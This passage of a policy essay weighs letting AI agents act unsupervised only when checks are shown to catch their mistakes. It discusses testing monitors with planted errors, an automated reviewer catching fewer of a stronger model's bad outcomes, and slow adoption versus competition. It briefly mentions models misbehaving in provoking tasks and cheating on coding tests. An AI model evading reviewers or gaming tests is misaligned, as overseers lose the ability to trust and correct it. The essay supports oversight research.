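Incidents create some commercial pressure for caution. OpenAI says that securing its systems after the Hugging Face breach was very costly and delayed its research, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. But this pressure is weak when customers or bystanders bear the loss, or when nobody can trace the harm to the model.

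### Giving agents more freedom as checks improve

A third policy, which applies Green's proposal to AI companies, would let an agent act alone only where the company had shown that someone or something catches the agent's mistakes. This policy would limit how much a model may do unsupervised rather than which subjects it may discuss.

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of jobs, and the company will accept one undetected mistake in 1,000 jobs. A check on the agent's work must then catch at least 95% of mistakes. To test the check, the company could plant errors in finished work and count how many it finds. If the check found all of 59 planted errors, the company could be 95% confident that the check catches at least 95% of errors like those. If the check missed any, the company would need a longer test or would keep a person in charge of each step.

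However, the agent's own mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones. OpenAI's results for Astra are weak evidence of this. In computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, an automated reviewer cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes by four fifths, from 22% to 4.3%, but cut Astra's by only a quarter, from 2.4% to 1.8%. Astra was still safer overall, and with so few failures the difference may be partly chance. But the mistakes a better agent still makes may be mostly ones that a reviewer can't see, so a company would have to retest its checks with every new model.

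For work like the Brazil memo, no one could honestly show through testing that the check catches 95% of bad advice. The agent could still research and draft the memo, but it couldn't sign the lease. This preserves much of AI's value in hard-to-check work if people have time to make the final decision.

The policy's drawbacks are easier to see than its benefits, which are mostly prevented accidents. Monitoring uses extra computing power, and agents that wait for approval are slower. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which a researcher at Anthropic adapted from an internal document, points out that training AI for long tasks such as running a company has a lot of economic value. A customer who wants an AI to run a company won't want it to stop and ask for approval. The researcher thinks people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly, so companies could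 introduce this policy while its drawbacks are comparatively small.

### Whether slow adoption gives people time

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably see less need for any of these policies, because they expect institutions to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are serious. They looked at about 50 cases where organisations make decisions using predictions about individuals, such as assessments of criminal or insurance risk, and found that most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads had to be safe enough to allow the next. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

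The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also gives some support to the claim that valuable work is hard to check. Sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers, but automating it would change little, whereas automating the preparation of legal filings would transform the profession, and reasonable lawyers disagree about what makes a good filing. On this view, the difficulty of checking is one of the things that slow adoption, which gives society time to develop better checks before it depends on the uses that are hardest to check.

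The counterargument is that competition shortens the delay. Anthropic writes in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company no longer promises to follow its own recommendations for the industry regardless of what competitors do. According to AiNews, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says honesty about such limits is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that others may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

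Hospitals don't have to buy AI because developers are competing, so the argument for slow adoption still holds fairly well for medicine and other regulated work. It is much weaker for personal advice, where users need nobody's permission, and weakest inside the AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research as soon as it is ready. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a November commitment by Dario Amodei that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model to improve future models. Amodei acknowledges that this is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses elsewhere in the post. Two weeks is long enough to find out whether a model cheats on coding tests, but too short to find out whether its judgments about research were right.
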